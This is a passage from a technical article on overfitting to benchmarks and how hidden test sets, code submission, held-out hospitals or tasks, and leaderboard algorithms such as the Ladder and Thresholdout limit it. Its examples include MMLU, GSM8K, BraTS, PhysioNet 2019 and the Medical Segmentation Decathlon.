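Then they trained all 56 models on the same practice questions before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones much less, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

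This result alone doesn't rule out that newer models had memorised MMLU questions. The experiments on question format are more informative about that. ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, also have four possible answers per question, but the prompt normally doesn't list them. Instead, the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, a format known as "cloze". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both benchmarks as multiple-choice tests and converted MMLU to the cloze format.

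| Test and format | Lead of newer models at equal computing power | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice (usual) | 7 points | not significant |
| MMLU, cloze | not significant | – |
| ARC and HellaSwag, cloze (usual) | not significant | – |
| ARC and HellaSwag, multiple choice | large, roughly as on MMLU | not significant |
| GSM8K (usual) | 19 points | not significant |

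Newer models lead only when the answer options are listed, even though the questions are the same. If they had memorised the MMLU questions, they should have kept some advantage in the cloze version. It is much more likely that they had become better at picking a letter from a list. As a further check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice to the older models only. The practised models gained a lead of about the same size over unpractised models, and this lead disappeared after both groups received further practice.

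The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 maths problems may teach a model maths as well as a format. The newer models' 19-point lead could then reflect a real skill that they had learned earlier and that the older models learned during the experiment. The result still undermines the idea that newer models were better at turning computing power into general ability.

Equal practice also changes which models look best. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After practice, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking, and one model moved 21 places. Whether a model has an ability at all can depend on practice. Older models needed roughly as much computing power as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model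 to beat guessing on MMLU, but after 64,000 practice questions, the computing power of the 410-million-parameter version was enough.

A hidden set of new multiple-choice questions would not reveal any of this, because a model that is good at multiple choice will do well on those too. Practice raises E, the expected score on new items, but may not change G, success at the goal. An evaluator can detect the difference by changing the format or by giving every model the same practice.

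Later work suggests that practice and contamination are hard to tell apart. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and finds material that works much like sample questions from major reasoning benchmarks. Training on such material can raise the score on one benchmark without a matching gain in reasoning elsewhere. This can happen even if no test question has leaked, in which case searching the training data for copies of test questions won't find the cause.

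### The brain tumour challenge

Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, recalls how hard it was to find a metric for a brain tumour challenge that he helped organise. Models had to mark the tumour on an MRI scan and flag the areas where their predictions were uncertain, so that a surgeon would not plan an operation around a tumour that wasn't there. Under a naive rule that only penalises a model for marking healthy tissue as tumour, a model can get a perfect score by always answering "no tumour".

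The organisers noticed this loophole at the design stage and spent many meetings closing it and others. Once the challenge was running, participants had an incentive to find more, and the organisers revised the metric for the following year. Gal concludes that an evaluator should always assume someone will try to exploit the metric.

Mehta, Filos and colleagues (2021), in *QU-BraTS*, give the formula that the organisers used in 2020, after a preliminary round in 2019. It starts from the Dice score, which measures how well the marked tumour overlaps with the one that experts marked:

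Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of tumour voxels (three-dimensional pixels) the model marks correctly, FP is the number of healthy voxels it marks as tumour, and FN is the number of tumour voxels it misses. Scoring models by the percentage of voxels they mark correctly would be useless. About 99.9% of voxels are healthy, so a model that marked no tumour at all would score about 99.9%, while its Dice score would be 0.

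Each team also gives every voxel an uncertainty from 0 to 100. The organisers choose a cut-off, set aside all voxels at or above it as "uncertain", and calculate Dice on the rest. If the model's doubts are well placed, removing the doubtful voxels removes mostly mistakes and Dice goes up. On its own, this would reward a model that flags almost everything and leaves the surgeon to do the work. The organisers therefore also calculate FTP, the share of correctly marked tumour voxels that the model has flagged, and FTN, the same for correctly marked healthy voxels. They repeat this at many cut-offs and combine the results:

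score = [AUC(Dice) + (1 − AUC(FTP)) + (1 − AUC(FTN))] / 3.

AUC is the area under the curve of each quantity across the cut-offs, which amounts to that quantity's average. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, the model's Dice at the strictest cut-off is 0.970 on one scan and 0.975 on another, but it has flagged 10% of the correct tumour voxels on the first and 25% on the second. The formula, averaged over the four cut-offs they list, gives about 0.97 for the first scan and 0.95 for the second.

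Leaving a term out of the scoring formula would have changed the ranking. Team Alpaca, whose model flagged nearly all healthy tissue as uncertain, ranked seventh under the full formula but would have ranked second on Dice alone and first on Dice and FTP together.

The revised formula still had a loophole, and the winning team, SCAN, used it. *QU-BraTS* reports that SCAN's model never flagged a voxel as uncertain if it had marked that voxel as tumour. The team's own paper, *Uncertainty-driven refinement of tumor-core segmentation using 3D-to-2D networks with label uncertainty* (2020), confirms this and explains that the approach did better on the challenge's metrics than the team's original, more balanced measure of uncertainty.

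Suppose a model has a Dice score of 0.9 and has marked 10,000 tumour voxels correctly. At a given cut-off, flagging one voxel that it wrongly marked as tumour raises Dice by about 0.00004, while flagging one that it marked correctly loses about 0.00011, nearly all of it through FTP. Flagging therefore improves the score only if the voxel is at least 73% likely to be healthy, and a model that gave it that probability would not have marked it as tumour. The incentive is reversed for voxels marked as healthy. There are about a thousand times as many of them, so flagging one hardly affects FTN, and it improves the score as soon as the chance that the voxel is tumour exceeds about 1 in 400. A team that wants the highest score should therefore freely flag doubtful voxels that its model marked as healthy and never flag those it marked as tumour.

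That is a bad result for a surgeon. On one scan, SCAN's model marked tumour inside the brain's fluid-filled cavities and could not flag the mistake at any cut-off. Gal had given the danger of false tumours as the reason for the task. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their score. SCAN was also one of the better teams at marking tumours, so it's not clear that it won because of the loophole.

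The organisers based the final ranking on 166 patients whose correct answers the teams never had. SCAN also won comfortably on these patients, because the scoring formula was the same. A larger hidden set would only have given a more precise estimate of its winning margin.

### Where preparation ends

SCAN's team broke no rules and disclosed what it had done. Still, never flagging tumour is a clear case of overfitting to the metric, because it raised the score but made the output less useful to a surgeon. Whether practising on the test task counts as overfitting is more disputed.

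QA-base as the Soofi consortium intended it, without the GPQA accident, would have held rephrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. Droste and colleagues point to similar material in the training data of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. On a strict view, training on such material is already a kind of leak. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) counts a benchmark's training questions and standard prompts as leakage risks, along with its test questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) separates contamination from "biased overtraining" on the tested tasks, but describes the latter as a way to deceive the evaluation. The reasoning behind the strict view is that readers take a benchmark score as a sign of broad ability, but a model trained for 25 particular tests will score higher on them than its ability elsewhere would suggest.

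Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. A model that has only learned to continue text needs some training before it can answer questions, which is what people want it to do. A ban would also be unenforceable, because nobody can reliably tell what a model has trained on. They compare training on the test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and it became a normal way to prepare.

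The disagreement is largely about what a score is meant to measure. If the goal is a model that solves school maths problems, then practising them is preparation, however closely they resemble the test. If GSM8K is meant to measure reasoning in general, the same practice may raise the score without improving reasoning much. Whether training counts as preparation depends on whether G rises along with E, not on what the developer intended. In the lung tumour contest, a team that teaches its model to answer "tumour" or "no tumour" is preparing it for the job, but a team that teaches it the habits of two particular radiologists is overfitting to the metric, even if the team believes the model is learning to see tumours.

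Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model equal practice before testing. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it does not settle whether the practised skill is worth having. It is also expensive for the evaluator, and many tasks have too little practice material. The evaluator must also be able to train every model in the comparison, which developers of closed models may not allow.

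## How a hidden control set is set up and run

To set up a hidden control set, an organiser has to decide what to hide, who will keep it, how much teams learn about their scores while they work, and when to compute the final score. These choices determine which kinds of overfitting the set can reveal.

### What to hide and who keeps it

At a minimum, the organiser hides the answers. In the lung tumour contest, each team would download the 2,000 scans in the hidden control set without the radiologists' verdicts and send back a file of predictions. This costs almost nothing, but it lets teams study the scans. A team could pay a radiologist to label them, or adjust its model to their average brightness. *The Future AI in Healthcare* (Clifford, 2020) gives tricks like these as reasons to hide the data too. Clifford helps to run the PhysioNet challenges, a yearly series of contests on medical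 data.

To hide the scans as well, the organiser has each team submit its program in a container, a bundle with everything the program needs to run on another computer. The organiser runs the container on the hidden scans, using a machine with no internet connection, and returns only a score. PhysioNet's system gives the program one patient's data at a time, so that it can't compute averages over the hidden set.

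Escalante and colleagues describe stricter versions, in which teams submit the code that trains the model and the organiser runs it on data the teams have never seen. In the strictest, teams get only sample data and a description of the task. These versions don't suit large models, which are too expensive to train on the contest's machines, so teams have to train them on their own and submit the finished model.

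An organiser can go further and hide all the data from one hospital, a whole task, or the kinds of case in the test. The less the hidden data resemble the data the teams practised on, the more of the models' shortcuts the test exposes. But it also becomes more difficult to tell whether a model scored low because it was overfitted or just because the test was harder.

The organiser or the contest platform usually keeps the hidden data. This works for models that run in a container, but many commercial language models run only on their developer's servers, so the tester has to send every question to the developer. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) propose treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it over a network to a model. By that rule, a hidden set can be used only once with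 such a model. All of them are current or former Kaggle staff and so have an interest in concluding that contests are the answer, but the concern about leaks doesn't depend on that conclusion.

### Feedback and the final score

Kaggle's usual arrangement has four steps:

1. The organiser splits the test items into a public and a private part, and doesn't tell the teams which is which.
2. A team uploads predictions for all the items. The platform scores both parts but posts only the public score.
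3. The team revises its model and uploads again, as often as the rules allow.
4. At the deadline, the team nominates one or two of its submissions. The platform then reveals the private scores, which decide the prizes.

The private part is a hidden control set. Teams get no scores from it, so they learn nothing about its answers even after hundreds of submissions. This is why wacky boosting stayed near 50% on the private part.

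This setup is weak because teams have the private inputs from the first day. Escalante and colleagues recommend avoiding this with a final phase in which each team makes one submission on fresh data. They reproduce the plan for a 2022 contest in which models had to learn new image categories from a few examples. The organisers had 30 datasets from ten fields, such as insects, satellite images and plant diseases. They published ten datasets for practice, used ten hidden ones to give feedback, and saved the ten least familiar for the final phase.

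The rules must also specify which submission counts. PhysioNet's *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019) asked each team to nominate one algorithm, which didn't have to be its best-scoring one so far. A team that suspects its top score was luck can therefore enter a model it trusts more.

In the PhysioNet challenges, teams typically get up to ten scores, each based on about 20% of the hidden data. Clifford reports that almost every team's score still rises from one try to the next, then drops by about 5% on average in the final test. PhysioNet also withholds the final scores until the teams have presented their methods at a conference.

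### PhysioNet 2019 and the third hospital

The 2019 PhysioNet challenge kept all the data from one hospital system hidden from the teams. They had to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. For every hour of a patient's stay, an algorithm received up to 40 measurements and either raised an alarm or did not. The ideal alarm came six hours before the onset of sepsis. The metric rewarded early alarms, and it penalised missed cases heavily and false alarms lightly. A perfect algorithm would score 1, and one that never raised an alarm would score 0.

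In the data challenge described in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), the organisers published the records of 40,336 patients from two hospital systems, A and B. They kept back the records of more than 22,000 other patients from A, B and a third system, C, which they have never named. Each team could make five trial submissions and then ten official ones, all scored only on hidden patients from system A. After the deadline, the organisers ran each team's nominated algorithm once on all the hidden patients. Of the 104 teams, 88 had an algorithm that ran successfully.

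*Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) lists the scores by hospital. The table shows the five best official teams and one that ranked far lower.

| Team | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C (no training data) | All hidden patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get your signature? (1st) | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| Sepsyd (2nd) | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
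| Separatrix (3rd) | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| FlyingBubble (4th) | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| CTL-Team (5th) | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |
| CIS2216 | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.193 | 0.155 |

The winning algorithm had scored 0.54 and 0.52 on the published patients from hospitals A and B. It scored about 0.1 lower on new patients from the same hospitals, which is ordinary overfitting to the training data. There is no sign that the ten rounds of feedback inflated its scores, because it did equally well at hospital A, where the feedback came from, and at hospital B. The big loss showed up only at hospital C, where all of the top five algorithms would have scored higher by never raising an alarm.

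Teams' scores at the first two hospitals did not predict their scores at the third. The rank correlation between scores was 0.95 for hospitals A and B, but −0.03 for A and C. Reyna and colleagues also ranked the algorithms by AUROC, which measures how well an algorithm separates septic from non-septic cases, regardless of its alarm threshold. By that measure, the rankings at A and C matched closely (0.94), which suggests that the threshold caused much of the problem. A negative score means that the penalties for false or premature alarms outweighed the credit for useful ones, so a threshold that suited A and B probably set off too many alarms at C.

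An algorithm could win despite this because the final score pooled all the hidden patients, which gave hospital C little weight. The published figures imply a weight of about 13% (0.87 × 0.4335 − 0.13 × 0.123 ≈ 0.36 for the winner). If the three hospitals had counted equally, Sepsyd would have scored higher than the winner. An organiser who wants algorithms that work in new hospitals has to give the hidden hospital enough weight to affect the result.

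It is uncertain how far the negative scores at C reflect overfitting. Reyna and Clifford point out that they could match the hospitals only one variable at a time, and that C's patients or practices may have differed so much that no algorithm could have worked there without training data from C. CIS2216 did at least do better than nothing, scoring 0.193, but Reyna and Clifford regard the few algorithms that did so as inadequate in general. With only one hidden hospital, it's impossible to distinguish a weakness of the algorithms from a peculiarity of the hospital.

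### The Decathlon's mystery phase

The Medical Segmentation Decathlon of 2018 hid whole tasks from participants. Segmentation means outlining an organ or a tumour on a scan, and developers had usually built a separate algorithm for each body part. Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues wanted a method that could learn any such task from examples without human adjustment, so they tested learning methods rather than finished models (*The Medical Segmentation Decathlon*, 2022).

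In the development phase, teams worked on seven tasks, including the brain, the liver and the prostate. They trained on scans with expert outlines, ran their models on test scans without outlines, and could upload results once a day. The leaderboard showed them only their average performance. In the mystery phase, the teams received three new datasets: colon tumours, the liver's blood vessels and tumours, and the spleen. They had to train the same unchanged method on the new examples and were allowed one valid submission.

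Nineteen teams completed both phases, and a method called nnU-Net won both. Its median Dice score fell from 0.79 to 0.71, but the new tasks may have been harder, so this drop doesn't measure overfitting. The ranking is more informative because every team faced the same change of tasks. The rank correlation between the two phases is about 0.85.

Antonelli and colleagues conclude that teams had overfitted little to the seven known tasks, and say that no team in the top eight moved by more than two places. This is true of the top eight in the mystery phase, but the team Lupin fell from fourth in the development phase to tenth. Results from the following two years support their conclusion better, because nnU-Net, sometimes slightly modified, won 33 of the 53 other segmentation tasks it entered.

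Some teams opened several accounts to get around the limit on submissions. The organisers noticed suspiciously similar results from certain accounts and disqualified the teams. PhysioNet had the same problem in 2019. Teams that appeared to be separate had identical scores, and the organisers linked them through email addresses, team names and GitHub accounts. Organisers can enforce a submission limit only if they can tell which accounts belong to the same team.

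The Decathlon's organisers didn't have the resources to run every team's program, so the teams had the mystery test scans on their own computers and could have corrected the outlines by hand. Antonelli and colleagues acknowledge that containers would have been safer. A mystery phase also works only once. When the contest reopened, teams could tune their methods on all ten tasks.

### MOOD and the secret anomalies

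In the Medical Out-of-Distribution challenge (MOOD), the organisers kept the types of test case secret. Teams had to build algorithms that detect any abnormality in a scan, including conditions that nobody had thought to train for. If the organisers had announced that the test contained tumours, a team could have trained an ordinary tumour detector on other data and beaten algorithms that were better at detecting unexpected abnormalities. Physicists in the Dark Machines challenge likewise tested searches for unknown particles on a secret dataset.

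*MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) describes how the challenge's organisers kept the test scans secret. They gave teams 800 brain scans and 550 abdominal scans with no known anomalies. The hidden scans included normal ones, a few with rare natural conditions, and many with anomalies the organisers had added by inserting tumours or ordinary photographs, shuffling small groups of pixels, or leaving out slices. The idea of using photographs came from an earlier experiment in which most of the radiologists missed a gorilla in a lung scan. Making the anomalies artificially gave the organisers exact answers to score against. Some of the original scans were public, so the organisers also altered all the scans in an undisclosed way to stop teams from matching them to the originals.

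Teams submitted containers and received no scores from the hidden set. They saw only their results on four toy cases for each body part, three with a sphere of random brightness and one normal. Anyone could download these cases, so the results revealed nothing about the real test and mainly let teams check that their programs worked. *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge* (Petersen, Köhler and colleagues, 2020), the plan for the contest, had allowed three submissions per team. The final limit was ten, which did no harm because extra submissions revealed nothing more about the hidden scans.

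Zimmerer and colleagues report a strong correlation between the final ranking and performance on a simple toy test set, and suggest that developers use such a set as a proxy. That is encouraging, because toy cases are easy to make and an organiser can publish them freely. However, toy scores didn't count in the contest, so teams had little reason to tune their algorithms to them. The correlation could weaken if developers began to do so. Every algorithm's performance also varied a lot between kinds of anomaly, so a good average on a few kinds is weak evidence of how well an algorithm will detect a new one.

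### Data collected after the models are finished

The safest way to keep test data out of training is to test models on data produced after they are submitted. The organiser announces the task, collects the finished models at a deadline, waits for new data and then scores the models on that data. Sculley and colleagues describe several contests of this kind.

The Konwinski Prize is a version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Its organisers freeze the submitted models for three months, then test them on software problems that people reported on GitHub during that time. In the WSDM Cup, models had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and the organisers scored them on conversations that took place after the deadline.

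The CAFA 5 contest applied the same idea to answers only. The organisers gave 1,625 teams a list of proteins whose functions nobody had yet determined in a laboratory. Months later, they scored the predictions for the listed proteins whose functions biologists had published since the deadline. No one could have leaked the answers, but biologists choose which proteins to study, so the scored proteins weren't a random sample of the list.

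If new data don't arise on their own, the organiser has to create them. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems. Creating or waiting for new data takes time, and the new data may be harder or easier than the old.

### The half-public test of FACTS Grounding

Some organisers deliberately publish part of a test. FACTS Grounding tests whether a language model's answers stick to a document it has been given. According to Sculley and colleagues, its creators publish half of the test and keep the other half private. Outsiders can inspect the public half and reproduce the scores on it. If a model does much better on the public half, its developer may have trained it on those questions, intentionally or by accident.

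The two halves may differ slightly in difficulty, so the comparison should be with other models:

excess = (public score − private score) − average of the same difference over all models.

Suppose the public and hidden halves have 800 questions each, and a model answers 80% of them correctly. Each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2 points. A single model that had not memorised any answers would rarely score 4 points higher on the public half. But among 30 such models, there is about an even chance that at least one will exceed 4 points by luck, so a threshold of 6 is safer. A model that had memorised every public answer would score 100% on the public half, 20 points above its hidden score. One that had memorised a tenth of the answers would gain only about 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

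*Exploring novel algorithms for atrial fibrillation detection by driving graduate level education* describes a student contest on detecting an irregular heartbeat. One of the seven teams scored a perfect 1.000 on a public set of recordings and 0.881 on a hidden set. Another fell from 0.993 to 0.554 and finished last. The paper attributes some teams' very high public scores to overfitting. The last-place team's drop was far outside the range of the others, but the first team's drop of 0.12 was within it, since a team with a lower public score lost 0.17. The hidden recordings also came from a different source, which would have lowered scores even without overfitting.

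### Keeping the two sides apart

A hidden set can fail before the contest starts if the organiser splits the data carelessly. Suppose each patient in the tumour contest had four scans, and the organiser shuffled all 23,000 scans before setting aside 20,000 for training. Then 99.8% of the hidden scans would have at least one other scan of the same patient in the training data. A model could score well by matching a patient's ribs to those in a training scan and repeating the diagnosis. The organiser should shuffle the patients instead and keep all of a patient's scans in the same set.

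Splitting by row would be even worse with hourly records such as PhysioNet's, because an intensive care patient's data change little from one hour to the next. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, a later study that used the published PhysioNet records, instead set aside a random 15% of the patients for testing.

The unit to keep together depends on the claim the organiser wants to test. Splitting by patient shows how a model would do on new patients at the same hospitals. To test a claim about new hospitals, the organiser has to keep every patient from some hospitals out of the training data. The organiser also has to search for near-duplicates across the split, such as two versions of one image, because they may have different names and patient numbers.

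Accidental clues are a separate danger, because a random split puts them in both the visible and the hidden data. Sculley and colleagues give examples from Kaggle contests. In one, teams had to find simulated alien signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps in place, so teams could infer the answers from the dates. The program that added the signals also rounded numbers slightly more coarsely than the telescope's software did, which was enough to identify the altered files. In a contest on earthquake prediction, some teams found a research paper that described the test data and included a graph of them. Like the scanner mark in the tumour contest, such clues work equally well on the hidden items, so organisers have to look for them before the contest opens. For example, they can check whether a model can predict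 the answers from file names, dates and sizes alone.

### Choosing the size and difficulty

Escalante and colleagues warn against reserving a fixed share of the data, such as 10%, without working out how precise the resulting scores will be. Their rule of 100/E test items applies to a single score, and ranking two good models can take many more. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share d of the n test items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(d/n). With 2,000 hidden scans and d = 10%, this is 0.7 percentage points, so a lead of less than about 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a half-point lead would take about 16,000 scans.

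These figures assume independent items. If the 2,000 scans come from 500 patients with four scans each, and the correlation between a model's results on two scans of one patient is 0.5, the scans provide as much information as 2,000 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 800 independent ones. Rare conditions also need larger sets. About 7% of the published PhysioNet patients had sepsis, so a hidden set of 1,000 patients with the same sepsis rate would contain about 73 cases. If an algorithm detected 80% of them, the standard error of that detection rate would be nearly 5 percentage points.

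Very easy or nearly impossible items don't help separate good models from bad ones. Escalante and colleagues advise organisers to run several standard methods on each candidate dataset before the contest. They call the best method's shortfall from a perfect score the intrinsic difficulty, and the spread between the best and worst methods the modelling difficulty. A good dataset has a high ratio of modelling difficulty to intrinsic difficulty. In the Decathlon, the typical team had a Dice score of 0.94 on the spleen and the winner had 0.96, so there was little room to do better than the typical team. On colon tumours, the typical team had 0.16 and the winner 0.56, so that task separated the teams much better, even though no team did well on it.

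Measuring the items gap also requires a hidden set as difficult as the public one. The organiser can check this by running a baseline on both sets, provided its developers finished it before seeing any scores. The baseline has had no chance to overfit to the public set, so any difference between its two scores beyond chance must come from the sets themselves, and the organiser can subtract it from the other models' gaps.

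Many contests combine several of these designs. PhysioNet, for example, used code submission as well as a hidden hospital.

| Design | What it hides | Overfitting it can catch | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private leaderboard (Kaggle) | Answers and scores for part of the test set | Overfitting to the public items | Cheap, but teams can study the private inputs |
| Development phase, then one submission on fresh data | Final inputs and answers until the last phase | Overfitting to the development items | A second labelled dataset for each contest |
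| Code submission | Inputs and answers throughout | Overfitting to the public items, with no chance to label the hidden ones by hand | Computing, technical support and limits on model size |
| Hidden source (PhysioNet 2019) | A whole hospital | Overfitting to the metric through habits of the known hospitals | Access to another source, which may be unusual |
| Hidden tasks (Decathlon) | Whole datasets and what they require | Tuning a method to the known tasks | Several labelled datasets that work only once |
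| Hidden kinds of case (MOOD) | The types of anomaly | Tuning to particular anomalies | Building the cases, and secrecy that prevents outside checks |
| Data collected after models are frozen (Konwinski Prize) | Data that don't exist yet | Contamination and overfitting to older items | Months of waiting, and new data that may differ from the old |
| Half-public, half-private test (FACTS Grounding) | Half of the questions | Training on the public half | Small amounts of memorising go unnoticed |

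## Limiting what each reported score gives away

Teams need scores while they work, but every score reveals something about the hidden test labels. An organiser can reveal less by, for instance, scoring fewer submissions, publishing only clear improvements, or adding random noise to each score. These methods limit overfitting to the test items, but not to the metric.

### The guarantee for models fixed in advance

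Suppose developers finish k models before anyone runs them on the n test items. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, none of the k scores then differs from the model's expected score by more than

√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the risk of failure that the organiser accepts, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a single model, the chance that the score is off by more than ε in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). For k models, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

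For k = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, 2k/δ is 40,000, and its natural logarithm is 10.6. With 10,000 test items, the limit is √(10.6 / 20,000), or about 2.3 percentage points. With 100 items, it is about 23 points, so a model that scores 70% might have an expected score between 47% and 93%. The number of models matters much less, since testing a million models instead of a thousand on the 10,000 items raises the limit only from 2.3 to 3.0 points.

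### Counting every model a team might submit

Adaptive reuse breaks this proof at its first step, because Hoeffding's inequality requires test items that are independent of the model.

Hardt and Recht repair the proof by counting more models. A team could write down its whole strategy before the contest: submit model A first, then model B if A gets 8,512 items right, model C if A gets 8,513 right, and so on for every possible score. The resulting tree contains every model the team could submit, all fixed in advance, so the formula holds again if k is the number of models in the tree.

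A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so k adaptive submissions give a tree of about (n + 1)^(k−1) models. The logarithm of this number is (k − 1) × ln(n + 1), so the limit grows with √k instead of the √(ln k) that applies to models fixed in advance. With 10,000 items, the limit is 1.7 points for ten models fixed in advance and 6.6 points for ten adaptive submissions. For 1,000 adaptive submissions it is 68 points, which is too loose to be useful.

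The size of the tree depends on how much information the replies contain. An exact score on 10,000 items carries up to log₂(10,001), or 13.3, bits. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out, if all the replies a developer has received fit into B bits, they can have led to at most 2^B different models. The limit for the next model is then

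√( (B ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

An organiser can therefore improve the guarantee by giving shorter replies. If the leaderboard answered only "yes" or "no" to each of the 1,000 submissions, the limit would fall from 68 points to 19. If at most five of the answers were "yes", it would fall to 4.4, because a sequence of almost all "no" answers takes few bits to record.

Wacky boosting inflates a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), so the growth with √k is not just a weakness of the proof. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), adding well-chosen noise to the scores improves the worst case from √(k/n) to roughly k^(1/4)/√n. For 1,000 submissions on 10,000 items, that is a drop from 32 points to 6, ignoring constants. Beyond about n² submissions, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm that runs in a reasonable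 time can keep giving accurate scores to an adversary who chooses each model based on earlier scores.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. It only has to show how good each team's best model is, and Blum and Hardt realised that this is a much easier problem. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this for a metric such as accuracy:

1. The organiser chooses a step η, such as 1 percentage point.
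2. The leaderboard publishes the team's first score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. If a later submission beats the published score by more than η, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded in the same way.
4. Otherwise, it shows the old score again.

Here are six invented submissions to the tumour contest, with a step of 1 point:

| Submission | Actual score on the public set | Score it has to exceed | Published score |
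|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3 | – | 81 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 82 | 81 |
| 3 | 82.4 | 82 | 82 |
| 4 | 79.8 | 83 | 82 |
| 5 | 82.9 | 83 | 82 |
| 6 | 84.6 | 83 | 85 |

The team gets the same reply to its fourth submission, its worst, as to its fifth, its best so far. This is frustrating, but it stops the team from collecting small gains that are mostly luck.

Each new score the Ladder publishes is at least one step above the last, and no score can exceed 100%. With steps of 1 point, the published score can therefore change only about a hundred times, however many submissions the team makes. A list of when each change happened and what the new score was is enough to record all the replies. The n² barrier doesn't apply because it concerns algorithms that must score every submission accurately, and the Ladder gives most submissions no score.

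Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published score and the highest expected score among the models submitted so far. They prove that with a suitable step this error is very likely to be at most of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The cube root comes from balancing two errors. Rounding the published score to steps of size η adds an error of about η. Smaller steps reduce that error but let the score change more often, up to about 1/η times. With n test items, the information in those changes adds an error of about √(1/(ηn)), ignoring logarithms. The two errors are equal when η is about n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many test items, compared with four times as many for ordinary sampling error.

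The number of submissions k appears only inside the logarithm, which is a big improvement in theory, but the practical guarantee is still poor. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the constants in the proof give a limit of about 16 points, and reaching it requires publishing scores in steps of about 5 points, which few organisers would do.

For real contests, Blum and Hardt offer a version that needs no preset step size. It compares the new submission with the team's previous best, item by item, and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. If the two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 scans, the new one must get a net gain of more than 10 correct scans. If they disagree on only ten, it needs a net gain of at least four. This test is lenient, since a useless change that alters ten verdicts at random has about a 17% chance of a net gain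 of four or more.

They tried this version on the Kaggle photo-quality contest, rerunning its leaderboards with all 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. Among the top ten entries, the sixth and eighth swapped places on the private leaderboard, and the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order on the public one. Those changes were well within the noise. When they tested the public top ten on the private data, the leading entry differed significantly only from the eighth and ninth.

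The rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary contest, but not that it prevents overfitting, because that contest had hardly any. The wacky boosting simulation does provide evidence of prevention, since the Ladder's score rose no higher than the best single random list would score by luck. Every new record makes the next one harder to set, so the attacker soon stops learning anything.

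### Thresholdout

The Ladder gives new information only about record scores. Dwork and colleagues take a different approach with Thresholdout, which gives new information mainly about models that have overfitted. It is meant for a developer who has a training set and wants to check many models against a holdout set, a hidden control set that the developer can reach only through the algorithm. For each model, Thresholdout does the following:

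1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score. Random noise in the threshold stops the developer from finding out exactly where it lies.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

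Suppose a model scores 84 on the training set and 82 on the holdout set. The developer gets back 84 and learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If another model scores 91 and 80, the developer gets a number near 80, such as 80.7, and uses up one of a limited number of such answers.

The proof relies on **differential privacy**, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. With enough noise, changing any one record hardly changes the probability of any reply. Here the records are test items, so the developer learns almost nothing about any single item and can't tune a model to it. The number of models the developer can check grows exponentially with n, the number of items in the holdout set, as long as the number of models that overfit stays well below n².

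Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with no signal. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was at least one standard deviation in the same direction on both sets. The analyst then predicted each label by a vote of the 500 attributes with the largest training correlations.

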